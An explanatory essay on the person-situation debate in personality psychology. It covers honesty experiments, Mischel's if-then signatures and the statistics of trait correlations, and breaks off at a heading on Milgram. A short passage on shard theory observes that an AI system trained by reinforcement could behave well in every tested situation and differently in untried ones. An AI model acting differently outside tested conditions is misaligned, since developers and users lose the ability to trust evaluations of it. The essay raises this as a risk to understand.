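# The person-situation debate, if-then personality signatures and shard theory's context-triggered values

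## What were personality psychologists arguing about?

The person-situation debate is a dispute in personality psychology about how much of people's behaviour follows from their lasting characteristics and how much from the situation they are in. It was fiercest from 1968, when the psychologist Walter Mischel published a book attacking the usual evidence for broad characteristics such as honesty, to the early 1980s. Mischel and his colleague Yuichi Shoda later argued that the way a person's behaviour varies from one situation to another is itself a lasting pattern. Shard theory, which two AI researchers proposed in 2022, describes values in similar terms, so psychologists' objections to Mischel may apply to it too.

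Suppose a schoolboy, Jonas, copies from his neighbour on most tests but has never stolen anything, although his classmates leave money lying about. One way to describe him is to place him somewhere in the middle of a scale from very honest to very dishonest. On this view he has a weak tendency towards dishonesty, which shows in some situations and not in others for various accidental reasons, so it is sensible to watch him in many situations and take the average. Another way is to describe his behaviour in each situation separately. Perhaps Jonas copies because he is afraid of failing and leaves the money alone because theft disgusts him, and he will go on doing both next year. If so, the difference between how he behaves in tests and around money is the most informative thing about him, and averaging removes it.

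Situationism is the view that behaviour depends mainly on the situation and that broad traits explain little of it. On this view, most boys in Jonas's place would do what he does, because tests tempt nearly everybody and loose change tempts few. Interactionism is the reading that treats Jonas's two habits as separate. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, describes it as a compromise, in which people do differ from one another and the difference lies in how each of them reacts to particular situations.

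### Traits and correlations

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, on which people differ. *You never narc alone!*, a paper on models of personality and narcissism, similarly defines it as a "relatively enduring way in which one individual differs from another". Calling Jonas dishonest means that he cheats more than other pupils do, which can remain true even if he, like everyone else, cheats less when a teacher is watching. Psychologists therefore look for traits in how people rank relative to each other, and they use a correlation to measure how consistent that ranking is.

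Five invented pupils each had ten chances to copy on a test in the autumn, ten chances to take coins from a desk in the same term, and ten more chances to copy in the spring. The numbers show how often each pupil gave in.

| Pupil | Copied, autumn | Took coins, autumn | Copied, spring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ella | 5 | 4 | 4 |

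To correlate the first two columns, write each number as a distance from its column's average, which is 3 throughout. Anna is 2 below average on copying and exactly average on coins. Multiply each pupil's two distances together and add up the results:

(−2)(0) + (−1)(−2) + (0)(2) + (1)(−1) + (2)(1) = 3

Then divide by the largest total that columns with this much spread could give. The squared distances add up to 10 in each column, so the divisor is √(10 × 10) = 10, and the correlation, written *r*, is .30. In general:

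*r* = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A correlation of +1 means that the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. For comparison, W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by the trait psychologist David Funder, gives the correlation between a weather station's altitude and its average daily temperature as −.34. If every pupil in the table had taken two more coins, the correlation would still be .30. So a situation can raise or lower everyone's behaviour without affecting a trait, as long as it changes everyone's behaviour about equally.

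Both camps also spoke of the variance that a trait explains. Variance measures how widely scores spread, and is the average of their squared distances from the mean. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in one column that a straight-line prediction from the other column accounts for. With *r* = .30 that share is 9 per cent, and with *r* = .40 it is 16 per cent. Whether these shares are as meagre as they sound became one of the main quarrels. The remaining 91 or 84 per cent cannot all be attributed to the situation, because it also includes measurement error, chance, and any stable personal pattern like the one Jonas may have.

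Variance can also be split into differences between people and differences within each person from one moment to the next. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, a recent study that collected repeated reports of momentary behaviour in daily life, put the between-person share at .48 for extraversion and .58 for agreeableness. So roughly half of the variation came from people having different averages, and the rest from the same people acting differently at different times. Each camp could cite figures like these as support.

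### Consistency across situations and stability over time

Comparing the first two columns of the table gives cross-situational consistency, which is how far people keep the same rank order from one kind of situation to another. Comparing the first and third gives temporal stability, which is how far they keep the same rank order when the same kind of situation recurs. In the invented class, consistency is .30 and stability is .90. A psychologist looking at stability could therefore report that the pupils' behaviour is highly predictable, while one looking at consistency could report that it is hardly predictable at all.

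Much of the dispute came from confusing these two. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004), Mischel described a study in which college students' sense of their own consistency was related to how stable they were within similar situations, but not to how much they varied from one type of situation to another. If that holds generally, the everyday belief in broad traits has a real basis, though a narrower one than people suppose. Most of us see a given acquaintance in the same few settings. Jonas's maths teacher, for example, sees him on test days, so "dishonest" accurately describes the behaviour she sees.

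Philosophers later took up the same distinction with a stricter standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes John Doris's version, in which a full character trait requires both stability and consistency. In his example, a temperate person shows restraint every time she eats at a restaurant (stability), and also at home, at airports, with drink and with sex (consistency). Doris requires the behaviour itself to appear reliably, whereas a high correlation requires only that people keep the same rank relative to one another. If everyone in a class cheated constantly, some a little more than others and always in the same order, the correlation would be perfect even though nobody was honest.

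Both measures depend on what counts as the same kind of situation. If a spelling test and a maths test are the same kind, the correlation between behaviour in the two measures stability; if they are different kinds, it measures consistency. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, point out that earlier researchers had mostly sorted situations by place and activity, such as the dining hall, the playground or the arithmetic test. Mischel and Shoda preferred to sort by psychological features, such as whether a partner is criticising or ignoring you. Knowing how someone behaves in woodworking class helps predict their behaviour only in that class, whereas criticism occurs nearly everywhere, so knowing how they react to it helps predict their behaviour in places where nobody has yet watched them.

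Funder and Fleeson both use the example of talkative party guests, but they interpret the same size of correlation differently. In W. W. Norton's chapter, Funder expects the guest who talks most at a party to also talk most in the queue at a vehicle-licensing office. Fleeson, considering correlations of about .3 to .4, says that the biggest talkers at a party are unlikely to be the biggest talkers in a seminar. The settings differ, but I suspect the disagreement is mostly one of emphasis.

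With a correlation of that size, the guest who talks the most at the party is more likely than any other guest to talk the most in the second setting, but unless the group is very small, someone else will usually talk the most there.

### Elevation and shape

The figure below compares the averages and patterns of Jonas and a classmate, Mira. It shows how often each gave in out of ten chances, and the counts are again invented.

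```
                      Jonas              Mira
copying on tests      ########   8       #          1
taking money                     0       #####      5
lying for a friend    ##         2       #######    7
cheating at games     ######     6       ###        3

average                          4                  4
```

Each column of bars is a situation-behaviour profile: one person's level of a behaviour in each of several kinds of situation. Its elevation is the average level, and its shape is the set of ups and downs around that average. Jonas and Mira have the same elevation, so a score for overall dishonesty would treat them as the same sort of pupil. Anyone who had to decide which of them should look after the class funds would want the shapes. (Researchers usually first subtract what is normal for each situation, so that the shape shows how a person departs from other people and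 leaves out the fact that some situations tempt everyone.)

Chance alone will make any profile jagged, so what matters is whether the same shape recurs. Suppose Jonas's counts in the spring, in the same order, are 6, 2, 5 and 3. His average is still 4, and the correlation between his autumn and spring profiles is .60. This correlation is computed across situations for one pupil, whereas the earlier ones were computed across pupils. Mischel and Shoda argue that if each pupil had a single level of dishonesty and all other variation were chance, these correlations should average zero over many pupils. If the average is clearly above zero, the pupils have if-then signatures, which are profile shapes that recur for the same person, such as "if there is a test, he copies; if there is loose money, he leaves it."

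The two findings are compatible. Members of a class could differ reliably in both elevation and shape, and Mischel held that real people do. He called reliable differences in elevation Type 1 consistency and reliable differences in shape Type 2. The remaining question is how much knowing a person's stable shape improves on predictions from their average alone.

### From the honesty tests to shard theory

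The argument is older than its name, and its main dates are these:

- In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published their tests of honesty in schoolchildren, which gave little support to the idea that a child is honest or dishonest across the board. A year later Theodore Newcomb met the same disappointment with extraversion, and he eventually moved to social psychology.
- In 1968 Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* gathered such results and concluded that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places. Most personality psychologists, as he later recalled, read the book as an assault on their field.
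- In the 1970s and 1980s the defenders of traits replied. Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 for aggregation, meaning that one should average a person's behaviour over many occasions before comparing people. Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that some famous effects of situations were no larger than the correlations Mischel had dismissed.
- In 1995 Mischel and Shoda published the cognitive-affective personality system, or CAPS, a network model of how a person's thoughts, feelings and goals turn situations into behaviour.
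- In 2004 Fleeson declared the debate nearly over because both sides had been right, the situationists about single moments and the trait psychologists about averages over weeks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reports that very few psychologists would now defend the situationists' original claims.
- In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory.

Shard theory holds that a value is an influence on decisions, tied to a particular context by past reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and the friend's presence later inclines the person to spend time with the friend again. AI researchers took an interest because developers also train AI systems by reinforcement. If the resulting values are tied to contexts, a system that behaves well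 in every situation its developers have tested may behave quite differently in a kind of situation they never tried.

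## Is an honest child honest everywhere?

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran the Character Education Inquiry, an attempt to measure character, at Teachers College, Columbia University. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Hartshorne and May (1927) split character into what children know, what they want, what they do, and the self-control that ties these together. They hoped to understand the whole by measuring the parts. They wrote paper tests of moral knowledge, one of which asked pupils whether it was their duty to report a classmate for cheating. But they did not assume that children who gave the right answers would behave accordingly, so to learn about behaviour they had to give children a chance to cheat and let them think that nobody would find out.

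The results appeared in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). The usual figure for the number of children tested is nearly 11,000, with ages from about eight to sixteen. *The Adaptive Liar* (Garcia-Rada, Mann and colleagues, 2018) gives about 1,100, which is probably missing a digit. The children were tested in classrooms, at home, in athletic contests and at parties.

### How the tests caught cheating

Each test needed a hidden record of what the child had done. In one classroom test, pupils answered questions and handed in their papers. The investigators secretly copied the answers, then returned the papers with a key and asked the pupils to mark their own work. By comparing the marked papers with the copies, the investigators could tell which pupils had cheated by changing their answers.

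Another method looked for implausibly high scores. Pupils had to shut their eyes and write numbers inside small circles scattered over a page. The investigators knew roughly how well a child could do this without looking, and counted a much better score as evidence of peeping. The athletic tests used the same idea. An adult watched a child squeeze a grip meter a few times and noted the best result, then left the child alone to make more attempts and write down the score. A tired child seldom beats an earlier best, so a large improvement was suspicious.

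To test for stealing, the investigators gave each pupil a box of puzzles with a dime in it, which the pupils later returned to a common pile. The boxes looked alike, but each had a hidden mark, so the investigators could tell whose dime was missing. To test for lying, they later asked the pupils whether they had cheated on the earlier tests and compared their answers with what they already knew.

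Supervision affected how much pupils cheated. *Time* magazine reported on a paper in which May described tests of 245 pupils at a Manhattan school. When teachers watched closely, 3 per cent still cheated, and when teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, those inclined to cheat did so. This is a large effect of the situation but, like the extra coins in the earlier table, it need not have changed the pupils' rank order.

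### The doctrine of specificity

The average correlation between different tests measures how consistently children kept their rank order. Later writers usually give it as about .23. Its square is .05, so a child's score on one test accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance in scores on another. If scores on both tests follow a bell curve, about 57 per cent of the pupils in the half of a class that cheated more on the first test will also be in the half that cheated more on the second, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation.

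Hartshorne and May concluded that children do not have a general trait of honesty that holds across situations. They thought a child learns separate habits in separate situations, such as not copying in spelling tests or not taking coins, and that these habits may have little to do with one another. This view became known as the doctrine of specificity. Mischel later emphasized the same results.

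Their own data supported part of this. As Garcia-Rada and colleagues recount, individual children were fairly consistent when they repeated a test in the same situation, so erratic behaviour alone did not explain the low correlations between different tests. The correlations were also higher between tests with similar motives or settings. One would expect both findings if children had habits like Jonas's.

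But if the habits were completely separate, correlations between unlike tests should average about zero, not .23. Each test was also short, and chance variation in children's scores would make the correlation between two tests lower than the correlation between the children's real tendencies. Averaging over more tests removes some of that noise. So the data are evidence against the idea that children are simply either honest or dishonest, but they are consistent with a weak general tendency.

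### Fifty-one boys at a summer camp

Cheating might be a special case, because children hide it and getting away with it once could start a habit. Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study concerned extraversion, which nobody has much reason to hide. Newcomb had counsellors at a summer camp for boys with behaviour problems record daily what 51 of the boys did. The records covered about thirty kinds of behaviour, such as how much a boy talked at meals, and Newcomb grouped these under a smaller number of traits. If the traits were real, a boy who scored high on one behaviour in a group should have scored high on the others.

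The average correlation between behaviours in the same group is usually given as about .14, even lower than for Hartshorne and May's tests. In a 1931 follow-up paper, Newcomb also looked at ratings that the counsellors had made from memory after camp, in which behaviours from the same group correlated at nearly .5. The counsellors had seen the boys every day and still remembered them as far more consistent than the daily records showed. This matters for the honesty debate because much of the everyday evidence that some people are consistently honest also comes from overall impressions.

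Fifty-one boys is a small sample, and a boy's behaviour at a camp for difficult boys may not be typical. Which behaviours belong to extraversion is also more debatable than whether stealing a dime is dishonest. A badly chosen set of behaviours would have given low correlations even if the trait were real.

### Burton's reanalysis

Some researchers disputed the doctrine of specificity. According to Garcia-Rada and colleagues, MacKinnon found in 1938 that people who cheated on a task were more likely to lie afterwards, and Brogden found an underlying honesty factor in a set of character tests in 1940. The best-known reply came from Roger Burton, who reanalyzed Hartshorne and May's data in 1963.

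Burton used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between children. If each test measured a separate habit, no weighted sum would capture much more than any other. The best one, called the first component, accounted for more than a third of the variance, and Burton took this as support for a general tendency towards honesty.

A third sounds much larger than the 5 per cent above, but the two figures measure different things and are quite compatible. Suppose there are *k* tests and every pair of them correlates at *r*. The first component's share of the variance is then

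share = [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

With six tests and an *r* of .23, this comes to 2.15/6, or 36 per cent. Even if the six tests were uncorrelated, the first component would account for one sixth, or 17 per cent, because it can always match a single test. With twenty tests and the same *r*, the share drops to 27 per cent. A first component that accounts for just over a third of the variance is therefore about what one would expect from a handful of tests that correlate as weakly as Hartshorne and May reported, so Burton had not found a stronger relationship than they had.

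Burton did show that the weak correlations follow a consistent pattern, in which children who are a little more honest than average on one test tend to be a little more honest on most of the others. He accepted that this was far from dividing children into honest and dishonest. The remaining disagreement was largely about whether such a modest tendency should be called a trait.

### Does dishonesty cluster by area of life?

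Honesty may also fall between a general trait and a single habit, with people honest in some areas of life and dishonest in others. Someone who pads an expense claim might also misuse the office printer but never lie to a friend. Garcia-Rada and colleagues tested this with 1,079 people in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States. A little over half were students, and the rest were adults approached in coffee shops.

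The participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to commit dishonest acts. Seven acts came from each of eight areas: work, government, business, romantic relationships, friends, religion, strangers and, for students only, academic life. The acts included putting false qualifications on a CV and lying to a partner who asks whether you are attracted to someone else.

The researchers then compared two statistical models. The first gave each person one overall level of dishonesty, while the second let that level vary by area. The second fitted much better among both students and other adults, so people are more dishonest in some areas than they are on average.

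With more than 30,000 answers from the students alone, however, even a small effect would be easy to detect. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, gives a rough idea of the effect's size. It was .93 for the 49 questions that everyone answered, and between .66 and .76 for the seven questions in each area. These values imply an average correlation of about .2 between two acts from anywhere in the survey, and of between .2 and .3 between two acts from the same area. Acts therefore cluster modestly by area, on top of a general tendency about as strong as the one in 1928.

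The researchers also sorted situations by where people were and who they were with, rather than by the psychological features that Mischel and Shoda preferred. So they could not have identified someone who lies whenever he is afraid of looking incompetent, whether at work or among friends.

A more serious problem is that the survey did not observe anyone's behaviour. *What Deters Crime?* (Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues, 2016) used a different questionnaire from the same international project, and compared how likely people said they were to break the law with their behaviour in a die game that paid more if they cheated. The overall correlation was .08. It was .26 in the United States and .20 in Germany, but not reliably different from zero in the other three countries. The true relationship is probably stronger than .08, because honest players can also roll well by luck, which makes the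 game a noisy measure of cheating. Even so, a survey of this kind is better evidence of how people see their own honesty than of how honest they are.

### Giving adults a chance to cheat

*It's the Situation and Your Disposition* (Markowitz and Levine, 2021) returned to observing cheating directly. It gave 114 students at the University of Oregon four minutes to find the two numbers that add up to exactly 10 in each of twenty number grids. The students believed they would earn 25 cents for each grid they solved, but only ten of the grids had a solution. Afterwards, half the students shredded their worksheets and reported a score, while the other half handed everything in.

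All of them also filled in a questionnaire that measures Honesty-Humility, one of six broad dimensions in the HEXACO model of personality. This dimension covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Markowitz and Levine wanted to know whether a chance to cheat affects high and low scorers differently.

Students with a shredder claimed to have solved 2.65 grids on average. Those without one claimed 2.30 but had solved only 1.80, and the difference between the two groups' claims could easily have been chance. The shredder seemed to make more difference to students high in Honesty-Humility, but only when the researchers compared the shredder group's claims with the other group's true scores, and even then the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .054).

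Honesty-Humility had its strongest correlation, −.40, with the number of grids that students in the supervised group actually solved. Cheating can hardly explain why students who scored higher on Honesty-Humility solved fewer grids, because these answers were correct. The students may have differed in effort or in skill at the puzzle.

Markowitz and Levine then analysed public data from many laboratories that had given a similar task to 5,757 people. People who had the opportunity to cheat claimed to have solved about 0.18 more grids on average, and there was no sign that the effect differed between people high and low in Honesty-Humility. Opportunity, Honesty-Humility and their interaction together accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variance in claimed scores. Much of the rest presumably reflects skill at finding numbers, which makes the task a poor way to study character.

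Simpler tasks have given clearer results. A participant tosses a coin in private, say, and reports whether it came up on the winning side. Nobody can tell whether a given winner lied, but the group as a whole gives itself away. If honest players win with probability *p*, and a share *y* of the group claims to have won, the estimated share of people who would lie after losing is

*d* = (*y* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

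If 70 per cent claim to have won a fair toss, *d* is (.70 − .50)/.50, or 40 per cent. Researchers can then compare *d* between people with high and low scores on a personality scale.

People who score higher on Honesty-Humility questionnaires do cheat less. Daniel Heck and colleagues pooled sixteen studies in 2018, with 5,002 participants, and found that the odds of cheating fell by nearly half for each unit of Honesty-Humility. *Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) confirmed the connection with 1,916 people and two paid tests of dishonesty. According to a University of Marburg summary (2024) of the paper, several measures of agreeableness also went with honesty, but none of them added anything once Honesty-Humility was known. This is much better evidence for a trait of honesty than Burton had, because the questionnaire and the behaviour are separate measurements.

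*Cheat, cheat, repeat*, by Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, examines whether the same people cheat from one task to the next. No single report in these games can show that someone lied, so the researchers developed a new statistical method. The University of Marburg (2024) describes the result as "notable consistency in dishonest behavior", contrary to long-standing assumptions.

These results contradict the 1928 findings less than they seem to. The researchers chose tasks with the same structure, including a coin toss, a lottery and a game in which people report something that only they know. In each, a person can make a false report in private for money. Consistency across such similar tasks is close to what was earlier called temporal stability, and Hartshorne and May also found that children were fairly consistent when the situation stayed the same. Their low correlations came from comparing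 unlike temptations, such as changing an answer and keeping a dime.

A strong enough situation can also hide differences between people, because when nearly everyone acts the same way, there is little variation for a trait to predict. In *Memory-Based Deception Detection* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2018), 75 per cent of participants cheated, and the cheaters did not differ significantly in Honesty-Humility from those who played fair. The researchers attributed this to the strong situation they had created.

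### Is honesty one thing?

So far "honesty" has covered copying, stealing, lying and false reports for money. Even quite consistent people may do some of these and not others, because a lie can serve different ends. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* describes games in which people high in Honesty-Humility sometimes misreported an outcome so that both players would receive the same amount, though this did not fully replicate. They lied for the sake of fairness, which is part of the same trait in their questionnaire. But *Cheating to benefit others?* (2023) found that such people were still less likely to lie when somebody else stood to gain.

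Psychologists and philosophers recently tried to avoid the problem by measuring truthfulness alone, which they defined as a tendency to express one's beliefs accurately. They ran six studies with 2,797 participants. In one, people read a bad essay and graded it for the researchers. They then learned that its author had just lost a close cousin, and graded it again, this time for the author to see. When the researchers took both traits into account, people high in Honesty-Humility inflated the second grade more, and people high in truthfulness inflated it less. Both effects were small, but they went in opposite directions, so a psychologist who used either scale as a general measure of honesty would miss something the other measures.

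Two of the other studies measured how much truthfulness varies within the same person. In the first, 199 people recalled occasions when they had particular goals, such as avoiding blame, impressing someone or delivering bad news, and rated how truthful they had been. About 90 per cent of the variance was within people, from one occasion to another, and only 10 per cent was between people. In the second, 181 people reported on their recent conversations twice a day for three weeks. In that study, 48 per cent of the variance was within people, so about half was between people.

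The two results come from the same six questions, and much of the gap between them probably reflects which situations the researchers sampled. In the first study, they had picked goals that pull hard towards truth or towards lying, and everyone went through a similar set. Ordinary life has fewer such moments. In another of the studies, participants went back over the previous day and rated themselves completely honest in 81 per cent of the episodes where honesty came into it. It follows that no single percentage can settle how much of honesty is due to the person. Anyone can raise the situation's share by choosing more extreme situations, or lower it by choosing milder ones. (All these ratings are people's own reports, with the weakness that the die game exposed.)

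In the first study, people's scores on the truthfulness questionnaire correlated at .25 with how truthful they said they had been on any one occasion, and at .53 with their average over all the occasions they recalled. The .25 figure is very close to the .23 usually quoted for Hartshorne and May's children.

### What can one say about a single child?

Suppose a teacher catches a girl changing her answers on a spelling test and wonders whether to let her collect the money for a school trip. Based on the 1928 figures, the girl has about a 57 per cent chance of being in the less honest half of children when it comes to money, compared with 50 per cent for a classmate. That difference is hardly enough to justify choosing someone else, and it is far from showing that she will steal. If few children steal, most of those in the less honest half may take nothing.

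The teacher can more reliably predict what the girl will do on the next spelling test. If behaviour on two such tests correlated at .70, say, about 75 per cent of the pupils in the half that cheated more on the first would also be in that half on the second. But a closely supervised test would be no guide to an unsupervised one, because nearly every child looks honest when the teacher is watching, including some who would cheat if she left the room.

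If the teacher had watched the girl in many situations, she could say more about how honest the girl is in general. She could also begin to see whether the girl cheats only in certain circumstances, such as when she is afraid of a bad mark. She cannot learn that from one spelling test or from an average correlation across thousands of other children.

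## What did Mischel claim in 1968, and was he right?

Psychologists in the 1960s often gave people questionnaires or showed them inkblots, inferred traits or hidden motives from the answers, and told hospitals and employers what to expect of those people. In *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel argued there was little evidence that this worked.

### The argument of the book

Mischel started from the low correlations that researchers, beginning with Hartshorne and May, had found between people's behaviour in different situations. According to Bay Path University's *Basic Constructs in Mischel's Social Learning Theory*, he found people fairly consistent in intellectual ability but much less so in moral behaviour, dependency, aggression and attitudes.

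In a passage quoted in *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009), Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of between .20 and .30 that researchers kept finding when they compared a questionnaire score with almost anything except another questionnaire. Two questionnaires often correlate much more strongly, as Mischel acknowledged, but that may only mean that people describe themselves in the same way twice. Mischel was describing what researchers usually found, but the coefficient soon became known as a ceiling on how well any trait measure could predict behaviour. In 1980 the social psychologist Richard Nisbett raised that ceiling to .40.

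Mischel suggested that nearly everyone believes in traits, despite the inconsistency of behaviour, because observers supply much of the consistency themselves. Newcomb's camp counsellors seem to have done this when they rated the boys from memory. The abstract of *Personality traits and the eye of the beholder* describes a strong form of this view, in which everyday trait descriptions are "largely erroneous constructions of the perceiver".

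The way people use trait words may contribute. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, describes Rothbart and Park's study of 150 trait adjectives. People needed fewer examples to call someone cruel or sly than to call someone kind or honest, and they withdrew the flattering words more readily. So classmates may call a boy dishonest after one theft, and may not change their minds even if he steals nothing for a year. They may be right, since a rare act can be revealing, but a word applied after one theft is a poor guide to how he usually behaves.

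Funder doubts that people generally overrate personality. If they did, he argues, they would regularly be surprised by how easily small changes in the situation alter what their children, spouses or students do. In his experience, people are more often surprised that large efforts to change behaviour achieve so little. This argument relies on common experience, and people could still overestimate both traits and their own powers of persuasion.

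Mischel concluded that broad traits were too crude to predict what an individual would do or to guide the choice of treatment. He thought the same of psychodynamic theories, which trace behaviour to hidden conflicts and drives. According to Bay Path University, he believed both approaches wrongly inferred a pervasive inner structure from a few responses. He wanted psychologists to study what people do under particular conditions instead.

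### Did he deny that personality exists?

A student once burst into Mischel's office to tell him that he was the correct answer to a question in a state licensing examination: "Which psychologist does not believe in personality?" Popular accounts still describe him this way. Live Science's *Is Personality an Illusion?*, for example, credits him with the idea that behaviour results only from the situation, not from personality.

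In *From Personality and Assessment (1968) to Personality Science, 2009*, Mischel (2009) reviewed what the book "said and did not say" and presented his later network model, CAPS, as the rethinking that followed from it. He had already answered the examiners in 2004 by quoting his original conclusion that global traits are "excessively crude, gross units" for describing the fine distinctions people make between situations. In that original passage, he also objected that trait descriptions miss the uniqueness of individual lives, which suggests he did not think that only the situation mattered. Mischel said he would not change a word of the passage. He added that if "personality" means describing people with adjectives that ignore the situation, he would let the examiners' question stand.

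In *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*, the philosopher William Alston found Mischel's position on traits less clear than this. In a 1973 article, Mischel said he was avoiding the question of whether traits exist. He denied only that broad traits were as useful as psychologists supposed for predicting behaviour and guiding therapy. He allowed that they could help with rough predictions and in everyday dealings with people.

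Alston objected that one cannot set aside the question of whether traits exist. Conscientiousness cannot predict pupils' marks, except by luck, unless pupils really differ in conscientiousness. Whether they do can be tested by watching a pupil in many sets of situations and seeing whether the frequency of conscientious acts stays roughly the same. Alston thought that the studies Mischel cited, if they showed anything, showed that people generally lack very broad traits. Readers therefore had some excuse for thinking that Mischel was denying such traits, but none for thinking that he was denying lasting differences between people.

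### Learning where an act pays

Mischel explained inconsistent behavior with social learning theory, which holds that people learn how to behave from the consequences of their actions and from watching others. Suppose a girl shouts at other children in the playground and gets the ball, but when she shouts at home, her parents send her to her room. Eventually she shouts in the playground but not at home. Psychologists call this discrimination learning, and it would not give her one general level of aggressiveness.

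This does not explain a low correlation on its own. If shouting got children what they wanted in every playground and failed in every home, all children would change in the same way and could keep their rank order, like the pupils in the earlier example who each took two more coins. The ranking changes only if consequences differ from child to child. Another girl's parents may give in when she shouts, while the children at her school walk away. She will then rank among the louder children at home and the quieter ones in the playground.

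The theory also explains the other half of Hartshorne and May's results. A child who meets the same consequences every time will keep behaving the same way, so behaviour should be stable as long as the situation is. Krahé quotes Albert Bandura, another social learning theorist, who similarly argued that whether behaviour changes over the years depends partly on whether the person's social conditions change.

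Mischel thought that telling situations apart was a skill. He argued that people do better when they notice small differences between situations and adjust to them than when they react the same way everywhere. Krahé cites a 1987 study by Wright and Mischel of emotionally disturbed boys, whose aggressive and withdrawn behaviour was more consistent in situations that demanded a lot of self-control and thought than in easier ones. Perhaps the boys fell back on rigid habits when they could not cope. But a trait psychologist could also explain the result by saying that hard situations bring out differences between boys that easy ones conceal.

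Krahé counts Mischel's social learning theory as one of several situationist positions, which broadly share the assumption that differences between people in the same situation are mostly measurement error. She adds that social learning theorists softened this assumption by allowing a person's thoughts and abilities to affect the response. The publisher's summary of the reissued Mischel (1968) goes further and emphasises the meaning that a situation has acquired for the individual. The summary dates from about thirty years after the book, so it may reflect hindsight, but the idea does follow from the learning theory. Two girls with different histories will interpret the same raised voice differently, and they take those histories into each new situation.

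### The person variables of 1973

In 1973 Mischel set out what he thought people carry from one situation to the next. EBSCO's *Walter Mischel's social learning theory* describes these "person variables" as stable differences in how people process information and respond to their surroundings. There were five kinds, which might apply to Jonas, the boy who copies on tests but never steals, as follows:

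- Competencies are what a person is able to think and do. Jonas may not know how to solve the equations, or how to ask for help with them.
- Encoding strategies and personal constructs are the person's habits of interpretation. Jonas may see a test as a verdict on him, where a classmate sees a routine exercise.
- Expectancies are beliefs about what will follow from an action or an event. Jonas may expect a bad mark to cause a row at home, and expect nobody to notice if he copies.
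- Subjective stimulus values are how much the person wants or dislikes particular outcomes. Two pupils may both expect praise for a good mark, but only one of them may care about it.
- Self-regulatory systems and plans are the rules and standards that people set for themselves, such as never taking a friend's belongings.

A "value" in this list is how attractive a particular person finds an outcome. The term is broader in shard theory, where any contextual influence on a decision can count as a value.

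Alston thought the list differed from traits more fundamentally than Mischel had noticed. Calling someone cooperative implies, among other things, that he usually agrees to reasonable requests, so it would be a contradiction to say that he is very cooperative but hardly ever agrees to one. But a man may have a strong desire for close relationships and rarely act on it, because he is even more afraid of rejection. Whether a desire shows in behaviour depends on his beliefs, his abilities and the other desires competing with it at the time.

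So inconsistent behaviour is direct evidence against a broad trait but only weak evidence against a broad desire. Jonas may want his parents' approval all day and copy only when approval depends on a mark. Alston therefore concluded that data on consistency do little to help us choose between the two kinds of concept. He also pointed out that if Mischel had wanted only to be more specific, he could have kept traits and made them narrower, such as a tendency to be aggressive in front of one's parents.

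But a psychologist who can adjust any of the five kinds of variable afterwards can explain whatever Jonas does. To make a prediction that could fail, the psychologist would have to measure Jonas's expectancies and values before the test.

### How low is .30?

Defenders of traits mostly accepted that correlations around .30 were common. They disputed that such correlations were small. Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin proposed a simple way to judge this in 1982, called the binomial effect size display. Imagine 200 people, of whom 100 score high on a trait and 100 score low, and suppose that 100 of the 200 go on to do whatever the trait should predict. If the correlation is *r*, the share of high scorers who do it is

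.50 + *r*/2

and the share of low scorers is .50 − *r*/2. With *r* = .30, that is 65 per cent against 35 per cent. Someone who predicted the behaviour for every high scorer and for no low scorer would be right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With *r* = .40 the figure is 70 per cent. In W. W. Norton's chapter, Funder says that this would be well worth having for an employer who is deciding whom to send on an expensive training course.

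The display's percentages are exact when both measurements are yes or no, but most trait scores and many behaviours are a matter of degree. If both follow a bell curve, splitting each at the middle gives slightly lower percentages, as in the calculation for Hartshorne and May's children.

| Correlation | Correct, yes-or-no measurements | Correct, bell curves split at the middle |
| --- | --- | --- |
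| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| .20 | 60% | 56% |
| .30 | 65% | 60% |
| .40 | 70% | 63% |

Success rates also look very different when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that only 10 per cent of pupils ever steal, and that an honesty test divides the school into equal groups of high and low scorers. If scoring high correlates at .30 with never stealing, 19 per cent of the low scorers and 1 per cent of the high scorers steal. A head teacher choosing a treasurer should therefore pick a high scorer. But the same correlation would be useless, or worse, for deciding whom to accuse of theft, because 81 per cent of accusations against the low scorers would be false.

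Another argument is that no single trait could do much better. Funder cites a 1989 paper by Ahadi and Diener, who pointed out that most behaviour has several causes. If *k* independent causes contribute equally to an act and nothing else does, each of them correlates with it at

*r* = 1/√*k*

With four equal causes the correlation is .50, and with eleven it is .30. Whether Jonas copies might depend on his honesty, his fear of failing, how much he has revised, where he sits and how closely the teacher is watching, so even a perfect measure of his honesty would leave much of his copying unexplained. This is a good reason not to expect correlations near 1, but it also supports Mischel's practical warning, because a psychologist who knows only one of eleven equally important causes can't predict behavior well.

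### Milgram's experiment on the same scale

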